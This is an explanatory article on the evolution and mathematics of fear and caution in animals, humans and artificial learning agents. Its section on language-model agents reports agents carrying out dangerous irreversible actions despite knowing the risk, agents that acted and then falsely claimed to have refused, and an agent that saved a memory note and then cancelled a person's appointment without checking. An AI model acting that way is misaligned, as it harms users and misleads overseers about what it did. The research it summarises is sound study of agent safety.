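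*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) compares defences such as vomiting, fever and panic to a smoke detector, whose false alarms are a minor annoyance compared with an undetected fire. Frequent false alarms therefore do not show that a defence is faulty. The principle also explains why doctors can often block a defence safely, since many individual responses are unnecessary. But blocking one can cause serious harm, as when a drug suppresses coughing after surgery and the patient gets pneumonia.

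When a defence can vary in strength, an animal should strengthen it until any further increase would do more harm than it prevents. This does not always favour overreacting. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, gives the example of fever, which can cause seizures above a certain temperature. If the body cannot control its temperature exactly, the best target is a somewhat milder fever than it would otherwise be.

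### Telling danger from safety

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions about uncertain signals, separates how well an animal can tell danger from safety from how readily it acts. The first depends on discriminability, which is the distance between the average cue from a danger and the average harmless cue, measured in standard deviations. The second depends on the criterion, the strength of cue at which the animal responds. The best criterion is the point at which

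probability of the cue if there is danger ÷ probability of the cue if there is none

equals

(share of cues that are harmless ÷ share that are dangerous) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a miss)

The impala loses 999 more units by missing a lion than by running from it, because it loses 1 unit by running even when there is a lion. This is the same rule as before, expressed in odds, since a probability of 0.1 per cent is odds of 1 to 999.

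Nesse calculates the results for an animal that meets nine harmless cues for every dangerous one. The table extends his example to a smaller cost of a miss. A false alarm costs 1 unit throughout, and both kinds of cue follow a normal distribution:

| Discriminability | Cost of a miss | Harmless cues that cause an alarm | Dangers missed | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 16% | 16% | 63% |
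| 2 | 1,000 | 91% | 0.04% | 89% |
| 4 | 10 | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 21% | 0.07% | 65% |

When missing a danger does 1,000 units of harm, sharper senses let the animal ignore most harmless cues. They do not reduce misses, which are already extremely rare. Even with sharper senses, about two-thirds of the animal's alarms are false.

Counting how often animals flee cannot show whether they differ in discriminability or in their criterion, but brain recordings can help. Recordings from the two species of deer mouse suggest that evolution changed the criterion, because both species seemed to detect the looming disc equally well.

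Nesse could not find measurements of the distributions of dangerous and harmless cues for any biological defence. Without them, the smoke detector principle is hard to test, because almost any rate of false alarms is optimal for some combination of cue distributions and losses from errors. To test it, researchers would have to measure both first and then predict how often the animal responds.

### Biased actions and biased beliefs

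Error management theory applies similar reasoning to human judgement. Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced it in 2000, and Haselton and Daniel Nettle developed it in 2006. According to the theory, if one kind of error regularly harmed our ancestors' reproduction more than another, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful error. Haselton and Buss used it to explain why men tend to interpret ambiguous behaviour by women as sexual interest.

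One objection is that unequal harms from the two kinds of error justify biased actions but not necessarily biased beliefs. The impala can correctly believe that there is almost certainly no lion and still run. If it also overestimated the danger, it would run too often. Suppose a rustle has a 0.02 per cent chance of coming from a lion, but the impala thinks the chance is ten times higher. It will then lose 1 unit by running to avoid an average loss of 0.2 units.

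A false belief could still help an animal whose decisions ignored how harmful each kind of mistake would be. An impala that ran only when a lion was more likely than not would have to exaggerate the odds of a lion 999-fold to make the best choices. It would then run from exactly the same noises as an impala that had accurate beliefs and ran whenever the chance of a lion exceeded 0.1 per cent, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour which one held the false belief.

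Researchers can ask people what they believe, so they could tell that the volunteers who overestimated how often shocks had followed pictures of snakes had biased beliefs as well as strong fears. The fear may have caused the bias.

### When danger is common

The simple rule treats each alarm as a separate decision with fixed consequences. But an animal that flees now may be hungrier later. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that uses one unit of energy in each time step and gains two if it feeds. It dies if it runs out of energy or if it feeds while a predator is present, and it can breed once it has stored ten units.

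Suppose the animal has stored five units and a predator is present in 10 per cent of time steps. Its chance of surviving to breed is about 90.4 per cent if it feeds safely, 85.6 per cent if it hides, and zero if it feeds while the predator is there. Hiding therefore lowers that chance by 4.9 percentage points when there is no predator and raises it by 85.6 points when there is one. The animal should hide if a cue raises the probability of a predator above about 5.4 per cent.

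In this model, animals should take alarm less easily where predators are more common, contrary to the usual prediction. Hiding there only postpones the risk, because the animal must feed later, when it has lower reserves and a predator is just as likely to be present. Where predators are rare, an animal can hide at a faint sign of danger and make up the lost meal in relative safety.

This reversal depends on the danger lasting. If a period of high risk will probably end soon, the animal should hide and wait. The usual prediction also holds if hiding does not use up reserves. If the animal may also die from causes it cannot control, it should become warier as predators go from rare to fairly common, then bolder as they become very common.

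Nettle and Bateson (2012) describe emotions as detectors of particular situations and argue that an animal should have a low threshold for detecting danger when danger is very likely. Trimmer and colleagues reply that this is right only if conditions may soon change. They cite an experiment in which cichlid fish used to high risk reacted less strongly to chemical alarm cues than those used to low risk, but they acknowledge that other experiments have given mixed results.

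An inherited alarm should vary with hunger and with how long a danger usually lasts. A fixed level of caution would make an animal hide too much when it is starving or too little when it is well fed.

### A fox that stops digging

Caution also affects what an animal can learn. An overcautious animal may never find out that what it avoids is harmless, while a careless one soon learns of its mistake by getting hurt.

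*Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2018) shows that this can happen even to animals that learn as well as possible. In its model, a fox comes across burrows one at a time. If the fox digs, it finds either a rabbit and gains 1 unit, or a badger and loses 1 unit. If it leaves the burrow alone, it gains nothing and learns nothing.

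In a good area, a quarter of the burrows contain badgers, so the fox gains an average of 0.5 units each time it digs. In a bad area, three-quarters contain badgers, so it loses an average of 0.5 units. The fox initially considers the two kinds of area equally likely. It has a 5 per cent chance of dying from other causes in each time step, which limits how long it can benefit from what it learns.

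A badger is three times as likely in a bad area as in a good one, so each badger the fox finds triples the odds that the area is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. When the badgers found outnumber the rabbits by one, the probability that the area is bad is 75 per cent. Digging again will lose the fox 0.25 units on average, but it should still dig, because a rabbit might be the first sign of many profitable burrows. When the badgers outnumber the rabbits by two, the probability is 90 per cent, and the fox should stop digging permanently.

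Some foxes in good areas will reach this point through bad luck. Let *r* be the chance that badgers ever get one ahead of rabbits. This happens immediately if the first burrow contains a badger, which has a probability of 1/4. Otherwise the badgers are one behind and have to gain two, which has a probability of *r*². Therefore:

*r* = 1/4 + (3/4) × *r*²

The relevant solution is *r* = 1/3. The fox stops when badgers are two ahead, and the chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

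Meacham and Bergstrom's calculation is consistent with this. Among foxes that had come across 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of those in good areas wrongly believed their area was probably bad. Only 0.2 per cent of those in bad areas made the opposite mistake. More than half of the pessimists in good areas had given up after finding badgers in their first two burrows.

A more persistent rule would help the one in nine foxes in good areas that give up too soon, but it would do worse on average. If good and bad areas are equally common, about nine in ten foxes that give up are in a bad area. Selection would therefore favour the more cautious rule.

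The fox's initial belief has a large effect on this error. Meacham and Bergstrom assume that it is correct, but the same arithmetic shows what happens to foxes in a good area if they inherit a different one:

| Initial probability that the area is bad | Lead of badgers over rabbits at which the fox stops | Foxes in a good area that stop digging |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 11.1% |
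| 75% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 90% | It never starts | 100% |

A fox that starts out 90 per cent sure of danger never collects evidence, so its own experience cannot correct the belief. Only natural selection could correct it, if bolder foxes left more young.

### Listening at the burrow

In a second version of the model, the fox can listen before it digs. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in good areas but only a little louder in bad ones, and a fox that finds a badger now loses 19 units. A fox that walks away still learns a little from the noise, so it can eventually correct its mistake. Still, after 20 burrows, 8.8 per cent of foxes in good areas were too pessimistic, while 4.5 per cent of those in bad areas were too optimistic. A fox could become too pessimistic without meeting a badger if it happened to hear noises more typical of a bad area.

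When the researchers also varied how common badgers were in the first version of the model, unjustified pessimism was more common than unjustified optimism in over 93 per cent of the combinations they tried. They suggest that similar bad luck contributes to human anxiety disorders, and that exposure therapy works because patients collect the evidence they have been avoiding. But the model omits some features of anxiety. For example, nerves may make a student do worse in an exam, but the fox's fear does not affect how many badgers there are. In the model, badgers also never kill the fox, and the area never changes.

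In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March described a similar problem, which they called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat whatever has gone well become biased against new and risky options. Suppose one option always pays 1 unit and another pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. A learner that tries the risky option once and abandons it if it gets 0 has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding it from then on, although both options pay the same on average. In the fox model, even an optimal learner can suffer from this effect.

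### People who avoid the edge

People behave similarly when a single bad choice can end their chances. Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016), in *Better safe than sorry*, asked 61 people to look for high scores by choosing among 21 numbers. Nearby numbers gave similar scores. Each round had ten turns but ended early if a score fell below a limit. About half of the numbers gave scores below it. People mostly chose numbers that were probably safe and then looked for the best among them. They rarely tried numbers that could have shown whether more of the range was safe.

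In a second experiment with 62 people, only half of the rounds had such a limit. People still tended to avoid low scores in the other rounds, where low scores had no special penalty. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people were applying what they had learned in the dangerous rounds. The rounds were short, though, which left little time to benefit from exploring.

Fear can also persist when avoidance means giving up a reward. Boschet, Scherbaum and Pittig (2022), in *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, taught 40 people that an orange triangle usually preceded an unpleasant electric shock. The volunteers then made 324 choices between 25 cents with a safe shape and a larger reward with a stated chance of seeing the triangle. There were no more shocks, but nobody told them this. They continued to give up larger rewards to avoid the triangle, and its influence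 on their choices declined only modestly. The rewards were hypothetical, so the experiment probably understates how readily people would face the triangle for real money.

### Fear that depends on uncertainty

A learner might avoid lasting overcaution by giving fear more influence while it is uncertain and less as its surroundings become predictable. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, tested this idea in simulated agents with two learning systems. One, which they call Pavlovian, learns how much pain to expect in each place and favours withdrawal. The other, which they call instrumental, learns the value of each action from rewards and pains together. The agent's tendency to choose an action is:

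(1 − *w*) × learned value of the action + *w* × expected pain

The second term applies only to actions that withdraw from danger. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, determines the influence of fear. It can be fixed, or it can follow a running average of how far outcomes differ from what the agent expected, whether better or worse.

The agents had to find a goal worth 1 unit in a grid where each painful square took away 0.1. Over 1,000 attempts, a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agents take more steps. With a weight of 0.9, fear dominated so much that they did badly on both measures. The flexible weight kept them almost as safe as a fixed weight of 0.5, with far fewer steps. It settled at 0.42 rather than zero because 10 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction, so some surprises remained.

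A fixed weight on fear can prevent learning, as an experiment in a T-shaped maze showed. The left arm led to a reward of 0.1. The right arm led to a reward of 1, but agents had to cross painful squares that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. Agents without the fear system chose the two arms about equally often. As the fixed weight increased, agents visited the right arm less and so learned less about the larger reward.

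These simulations gave the flexible agents two advantages that animals might not have. The researchers tuned the flexible weight's settings separately for each grid. They also taught the agents which way to withdraw by first training them in the same grid with only the pains. This training represents evolution, but evolution cannot prepare an animal so exactly for one place. However, the flexible weight started at zero, so the agents had no fear until something surprised them, which would be too late if the first surprise were fatal.

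### Virtual jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for flexible fear in 28 people using a virtual reality headset. In each of 240 trials, volunteers saw a coloured jellyfish and had to touch it or pull back. For two of the four colours, the correct action brought a painful shock 20 per cent of the time and the wrong action 80 per cent of the time. For the other two, either action brought a shock half the time during the first 120 trials, after which the correct action became about as effective as it was for the first two. Volunteers received about 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing.

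The researchers expected people to pull back too readily while the shocks were uncontrollable, and less so afterwards. Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect. When the researchers compared how well computer models predicted the data, a model with a flexible fear weight did better than one with a fixed weight, both for choices alone and for choices and reaction times together. In the flexible model, the estimated weight of fear declined over the trials. But the largest improvement came from adding a general tendency, unrelated to fear, to touch the jellyfish.

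This is limited support for the theory. Uncertainty only decreased during the task, so another gradual change, such as getting used to the shocks, might also have favoured the flexible model. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half. They also accept that a single learning system more sensitive to punishment might produce similar behaviour.

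### When fear should fade

How quickly a fear should fade depends on how much a harmless encounter reveals. Suppose an animal considers an unfamiliar kind of snake 50 per cent likely to be venomous. As before, the animal loses 1 unit by being cautious and 1,000 from a venomous bite, so it should stay cautious while the chance of such a bite exceeds 0.1 per cent. This ignores any benefit from learning more about the snake.

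If a venomous snake bites in half of close encounters, an animal is justified in giving up its fear after nine harmless ones. If such a snake bites in only one encounter in 100, the animal needs 219 harmless encounters. It would have an 89 per cent chance of being bitten during that many encounters if the snake were venomous. A fear of rare but deadly harm should therefore persist through a long run of harmless encounters.

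Surprise is a poor guide to such dangers, because nothing unexpected happens until the harm occurs. With the settings in Mahajan and colleagues' main grid, 100 encounters without surprise would reduce the running average used to set the fear weight to about 0.2 per cent of its starting value. But after 100 harmless encounters with the snake that seldom bites, the animal should still consider it 27 per cent likely to be venomous, and the chance of a bite would be almost three times the threshold. A flexible weight suits frequent, mild harm much better, since the agent can survive the errors that keep it cautious.

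Evidence of safety should also reduce fear only in the situation it concerns. Mice that have learned to ignore a harmless looming disc, for example, still flee from a threatening sound. Even when a danger is deadly, an animal's fear should respond to evidence it can gather safely, such as the sight of a calm companion near a snake.

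## Artificial learners with built-in fear

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to get more reward in future. To find better actions, it has to explore, usually by adding some randomness to its choices.

An agent that explores at random near a cliff has the same problem as the young goat. Several research groups have therefore given agents something that works like fear. The designs differ mainly in where the knowledge of danger comes from and when. An agent can learn from its own catastrophes, or it can start with knowledge gained through those of simulated ancestors. Designers can also supply examples of danger or a cautious policy in advance, which is easy if a simulator can produce them and hard if it takes real accidents.

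### Fear learned from the agent's own catastrophes

An early design, intrinsic fear, dates from 2016. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues developed it in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018) to correct a weakness in deep Q-networks, agents that use a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. These agents usually train on recent experiences. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, those experiences no longer include examples of it, so the network forgets the danger and the agent drifts back towards it. A larger penalty does not help, because the network forgets that too.

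In a simple game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill steps left or right and earns more the higher it stands, up to 1 unit per step. If it goes too far in either direction, it falls off and the attempt ends. A deep Q-network quickly learned the solution, which is to turn back near the top, but with further training it began to step right every time and fell off.

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within *k* steps. After each catastrophe, the last *k* states go onto a permanent list of dangerous states, and the earlier states of that attempt go onto a list of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both lists. Its output then lowers the value that the main network learns to predict:

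learning target = reward + best estimated value in the next state − *λ* × *F*(next state)

Here *F* is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set *λ* to 40 and *k* to 5. A state with an estimated danger of 10 per cent therefore carried a penalty of 4, four times the maximum reward for a step. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

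The warning has to come early enough to be useful. In a task where agents balanced a pole on a moving cart, some kept failing because their fear models reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In more successful runs, the fear model often gave estimates between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones. The researchers settled on a *k* of 20 for this task.

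Fear can also reduce an agent's reward, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent following the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction *ε* of the time, a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most *λ* × *ε*. With a *λ* of 0.5 and an *ε* of 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

However, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for danger. In the video game Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest they scored higher but lost about as many lives as without it, possibly because they had found a strategy that traded lives for points.

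Intrinsic fear most closely resembles taste aversion in animals. A rat inherits a signal for illness and learns which tastes precede it. With intrinsic fear, the designer specifies what counts as a catastrophe, and the agent learns which states precede one. But the rat usually learns from a dose it survives, whereas the agent's list of dangerous states is empty until its first catastrophe. The method works in a video game because the player gets another life. Where catastrophes are irreversible, it would protect only agents that could use a list compiled from the failures of others.

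### An evolved instinct network

Simulated evolution can give an agent knowledge of danger before it starts learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) drew partly on rats' unlearned avoidance of a chemical in carnivore urine. Their agent has a policy neural network that learns during the agent's lifetime and an evolved instinct network that stays fixed during that time and can override the policy network's actions.

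At each step, the policy network proposes a movement, with some random variation for exploration. The instinct network proposes a movement of its own and also produces a signal *s* between 0 and 1, which determines how much each proposal counts:

final action = *s* × policy action + (1 − *s*) × instinct action

The agent applies this rule separately to horizontal and vertical movement. When *s* is 1, the policy network determines the movement alone, and when *s* is 0, the instinct network does. Suppose the policy network outputs a move of 0.08 units right, towards a hazard, while the instinct network outputs a move of 0.1 units left and sets *s* to 0.25. The first move is multiplied by 0.25, giving 0.02 units right, and the second by 0.75, giving 0.075 units left, so the agent moves 0.055 units left.

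Grbic and Risi tested the design in a two-dimensional world with four hazard zones. The agent starts in the middle and has to reach one of four goals. It senses its position and how close the hazards are, but not where the goal is, so it must learn the goal's location from rewards. Each step carries a penalty equal to the agent's distance from the goal, plus 10 if the agent is in a hazard zone. One step in a hazard zone is therefore as bad as about 16 steps at the starting distance.

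Each generation had 480 agents. For each goal, an agent explored for 2,000 steps, updated its policy network once and made a final run without random variation. Its fitness combined its results in the final runs with the penalties for entering hazard zones while exploring. The best 10 per cent then produced copies with small mutations in their instinct networks, initial policy networks, learning rates and amounts of random exploration. Agents did not pass on what they had learned. Each generation took about 3.8 million exploratory steps.

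After evolution, the researchers compared the complete agent with several alternatives, 20 times each. A goal score closer to zero is better:

| Agent | Steps in hazard zones | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct networks | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved policy network, no instinct network | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Plain reinforcement learning, no evolution | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Complete agent with its instinct network switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
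| Evolved instinct network with a random policy network | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct network entered the hazard zones as rarely as agents that had one, so the comparison with plain reinforcement learning overstates the network's importance for safety. The agents without it had evolved a cautious initial policy and, on average, did poorly at reaching the goals. The instinct network added the ability to learn new routes while staying safe. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the goal scores of agents without instincts varied widely, with a spread of 10.4 around their average.

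The last two rows show that the two evolved networks depended on each other. Without its instinct network, the complete agent still entered hazard zones far less often than an unevolved agent, so its policy network had become cautious too. The instinct network alone reduced a random policy's violations by only about half, so it would be unsafe to rely on it to fully protect an arbitrary learner.

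The hazards were also the same for every task, and evolution penalised every step into them. The tests after evolution used the same four hazard zones and four goals. Because the instinct network received the agent's position, it could have evolved to avoid those four places without any general way of recognising a hazard. Evolution could prepare the agents, like animals, only for dangers that recurred.

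In a follow-up, *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) trained an instinct network on one task where mistakes were harmless, then transferred it to other tasks where the agent had to learn safely. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, agents with the network committed significantly fewer safety violations than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and performed similarly. This is closer to what a robot would need, but designers still have to know in advance which dangers to include in the training task.

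Like the mouse's alarm at looming shadows, an instinct network works before any harmful experience and can take control of movement. But a mouse can learn to ignore a harmless shadow, while an agent with a fixed instinct network can never correct its false alarms. Death also gives natural selection much less information than the simulation gave. An agent that entered a hazard zone carried on, and its fitness reflected exactly how many steps it had spent there. When a hawk kills a mouse, the only effect on selection is that the mouse has no more offspring.

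### Fear learned from staged examples

A learning agent may learn nothing from dying, because the attempt simply ends. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simulated street scene, where stepping into the road ends the attempt without a penalty and the agent receives a reward only if it reaches a goal.

The researchers staged 38 sequences in which an agent took three moves towards the road, and 38 in which it took three moves in other directions. They trained a network with a memory to tell the two kinds apart. While a new agent learned to find the goal, this network compared the agent's three most recent views with the stored examples. The agent received a penalty if the views' similarity to the dangerous sequences exceeded a set threshold, so a low threshold made the agent easily frightened.

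The researchers ran each version five times for 1,000 attempts of up to 150 steps:

| Type of fear | Average steps per attempt | Average reward for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |
| Fear of single views | 61 | 0.000 |

The agents almost never reached the goal, so longer attempts mean they stayed out of the road for longer. With the two lower thresholds, attempts lasted 12 to 18 per cent longer than without fear, a modest benefit. Many attempts must still have ended in the road, since the averages are below 150 steps. For comparison, a method that could use a known optimal policy earned an average reward of 0.769.

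Fear of single views backfired because it penalised the agent slightly almost all the time. The agent learned to end the attempt, since that was the quickest way to stop the penalties. Natural selection would eliminate an animal with such a fear, but a designer can accidentally build it into an artificial agent. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using fear conditioning in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could cause unexpected risk-taking.

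The researchers modelled their method on how young animals learn fears from their parents, much as Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes. The examples let an agent learn about the road before entering it. But the monkeys learned selectively, whereas the artificial network can learn to fear anything the 38 dangerous sequences happen to share. Sanchez and colleagues warn that in tasks involving people, unbalanced examples could teach an agent a prejudice in this way.

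### Falling back on a cautious policy

An agent can also start with a policy that is safe but performs poorly, and return to it whenever a new action seems too risky. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SOOPER, an algorithm that works this way. Its cautious policy comes from a simulator or existing data.

The agent has a budget for the harm it may cause in one attempt, which the researchers measure as a cost. Before taking a new action, it estimates the further cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. It takes the new action only if

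cost so far + pessimistic estimate of further cost < budget

and otherwise lets the cautious policy act. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes an extra charge for uncertainty. Several neural networks predict what will happen next, and the more they disagree, the higher the charge.

Suppose the limit on harm is 10, the harm so far is 4 and the predicted further harm is 3. If the margin added for uncertainty is 5, the total of 12 exceeds the limit and the cautious policy takes over. If more experience reduces the margin to 1, the total is 8 and the agent can try the action. The action is as dangerous as before, but the agent has more evidence for its estimate.

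Between real attempts, the agent practises in a simulation built from its own data. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have gained. This encourages it to find actions that bring more reward without exceeding the budget. It also gets a bonus for exploring situations where its predictions are uncertain, so it gradually discovers which of them are safe.

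Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its cautious policy came from a simulator that did not match the real car exactly. Across five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its budget throughout. SOOPER also stayed within budget in five simulated tasks where the agent had to adapt to physical conditions different from those in its earlier training.

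This design resembles a rat's wariness of new food, because SOOPER restricts the agent most when the agent has learned the least. In Mahajan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the flexible fear was absent at the start.

SOOPER's safety guarantee assumes that the cautious policy is itself safe. This assumption could fail if conditions changed, as they did for fence lizards that lay still when fire ants attacked. SOOPER also needs that policy in advance. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on 2 million recorded steps from a simulated task, and collecting that many steps with real robots would be expensive.

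### Steering fear in a vision-language model

Some models may already contain fear-related patterns that researchers can use. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, to classify photographs of buildings after earthquakes as safe, restricted or unsafe. In the test, the model correctly identified only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings but labelled none of the 28 safe or restricted buildings unsafe. This suggested that its threshold for calling a building unsafe was too high.

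To find a pattern related to fear, Zhou showed the model photographs of frightening and neutral scenes. He first removed pictures of disasters and damaged buildings so that the pattern could not simply detect rubble. He then subtracted the model's average internal activity for neutral scenes from its average for frightening ones. While the model assessed the buildings, he added half of this difference to its activity, without retraining it or changing its instructions.

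| Change to the model's activity | Unsafe buildings identified, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Random direction of equal size added | 12 | 2 |

A direction related to happiness also had almost no effect. Adding the fear direction mainly shifted the model's criterion for raising an alarm and did not make it better at telling unsafe buildings from the rest. Measured discriminability fell from 1.52 to 1.03, although the first figure is imprecise because the unaltered model raised no false alarms.

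Whether the change is an improvement depends on how common unsafe buildings are. In the test, it identified 18 more unsafe buildings but caused 10 false alarms. If only 50 of 1,000 buildings were unsafe, the change would, at the same rates, identify about 24 more of them but cause about 339 false alarms. It would then be worthwhile only if missing an unsafe building were at least 14 times as bad as closing a usable one.

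The animal parallel is the difference in escape threshold between the two species of deer mouse, but the changes act at different stages. In the mice, evolution altered a step after detection. In the model, Zhou produced 94 per cent of the effect on identifying unsafe buildings by adding the fear direction only while the model described the photographs. Adding it only during the later judgement had little effect, so the intervention changed the description on which the judgement depended.

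The experiment does not show that the model feels fear. It involved only one model and 65 buildings. Zhou could not find a usable setting for sadness, so the direction might represent unpleasantness in general. A designer also has to decide when to add the direction, whereas a mouse's alarm responds to threats by itself.

### Language-model agents and irreversible actions

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model can use tools, such as a file system or a booking service. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that tool use makes mistakes more serious because a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's wrong action may already have changed something that nobody can restore. Such agents do not usually have a separate fear system, so their caution has to come from their general training and instructions, and the user bears the consequences if it fails.

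Having information about a danger is not enough to make an agent avoid it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) asked models whether it was dangerous to run a command that deletes every file on a computer. The models often answered correctly, but when acting as agents they were likely to overlook such risks and sometimes carried out the dangerous action. More capable models had the same problem. This is the reverse of a phobia, in which a person avoids a spider despite knowing it is harmless.

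More recent tests suggest that the problem continued into 2026. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used pairs of tasks to measure whether agents recognise when they should not act. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Skill at completing tasks was only weakly related to the ability to hold back, so better performance alone may not make agents safer.

Agents may also act before they have seen all the relevant information. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete results, which could hide a second item matching the user's request. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B sometimes made an irreversible cancellation. In 63 per cent of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

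There is some evidence that agents hold back more when an action is final. When the researchers repeated the tests with a reversible action on 13 agents, four acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often under one kind of incomplete result, and three acted 29 to 38 points more often under another. This caution is useful, but it did not appear consistently across the agents.

A harmless experience can remove a cautious agent's caution. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent running Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 to delete a scheduled job and told it not to ask for confirmation. The agent saved a note that it should not ask before destructive or irreversible actions. Later it encountered two appointments that looked like duplicates. Without the note, it checked the records in all ten runs, found that the appointments were for different people and cancelled neither.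 With the note, in all ten runs it cancelled one without checking. The cancelled appointment was the person's last before a deadline, so she also lost her application.

When mice learn to ignore a looming disc, their other fear responses remain intact. The agent's note, however, turned permission for one minor task into a general rule.

One possible remedy is to separate the check from the agent that acts, as an instinct network does. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* describes a verifier that examines each proposed action independently. Another component first describes the situation more abstractly, because models recognise risks more easily that way. Unlike an evolved instinct, the verifier relies on the model's general knowledge, so it could recognise dangers that nobody had penalised during training. But it can fail if the description omits the detail that makes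 an action dangerous.

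## Learning when a single mistake may be final

Evolved instincts and staged examples protect an artificial agent only from dangers that its training covered. Animals have the same problem when they meet something their ancestors never encountered. A learner that has no way to detect a danger must decide whether to try the unfamiliar thing at all.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an animal has 1,000 days to live and a familiar berry gives it 1 unit of food a day. It finds an unfamiliar mushroom that is either harmless and provides 3 units a day, or fatal at the first bite. The animal cannot tell which by sight or smell.

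If the animal starts eating the mushroom on the first day, it loses nothing in the harmless world but 1,000 units in the fatal one. If it never eats the mushroom, it loses nothing in the fatal world but forgoes 2,000 units in the harmless one. Waiting doesn't help, because the animal learns nothing in the meantime. After waiting *d* days, it loses 2 × *d* units in the harmless world and 1,000 − *d* in the fatal one. For every possible rule, including one that leaves the choice to chance:

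½ × average loss in the harmless world + average loss in the fatal world = 1,000

The animal therefore cannot keep both losses below about 667 units. If it had 10,000 days, the limit would be about 6,667, so a longer life doesn't help. Plaut and colleagues call a similar choice, between two untried actions, the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

The animal could do better with information about which world is more likely, with help, or with a less harmful test, such as the small first meal a rat takes of a new food. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* describes how, before that meal, the rat stretches its neck towards the food, inspects it with its whiskers and sniffs it. If a nibble of the fatal mushroom caused only an illness, with a loss of 5 units, an animal that nibbled first would lose about 5 units in the fatal world and 2 in the harmless one.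 Some dangers, such as a fall from a cliff, can't be sampled in small amounts.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment but can ask a mentor for help, as a surgical robot might ask a supervising doctor. The mentor then shows what it would do in the agent's current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and then act independently. The agent's regret therefore keeps growing if it falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

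For ordinary rewards, it is enough that the average regret per step falls to zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows. Catastrophes require a stricter standard, so the researchers also define a regret for them:

catastrophe regret = expected value of [log(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − log(agent's chance)]

Both chances cover all *T* steps, and the mentor's is calculated for the states that the agent visits. This total regret must itself fall to zero as *T* grows, because one catastrophe ruins the whole attempt, however many safe steps came before it. The table shows why a low average is not enough. It gives an agent's chance of surviving all *T* steps if its mentor would never cause a catastrophe:

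| Agent's risk at each step | *T* = 100 | *T* = 10,000 | *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ √*T* | 0.003% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 ÷ *T* | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 ÷ (*T* × √*T*) | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The risk per step falls towards zero in every row, but the total risk does so only in the bottom row. For that, the agent has to know how many steps it faces and be stricter when there are more.

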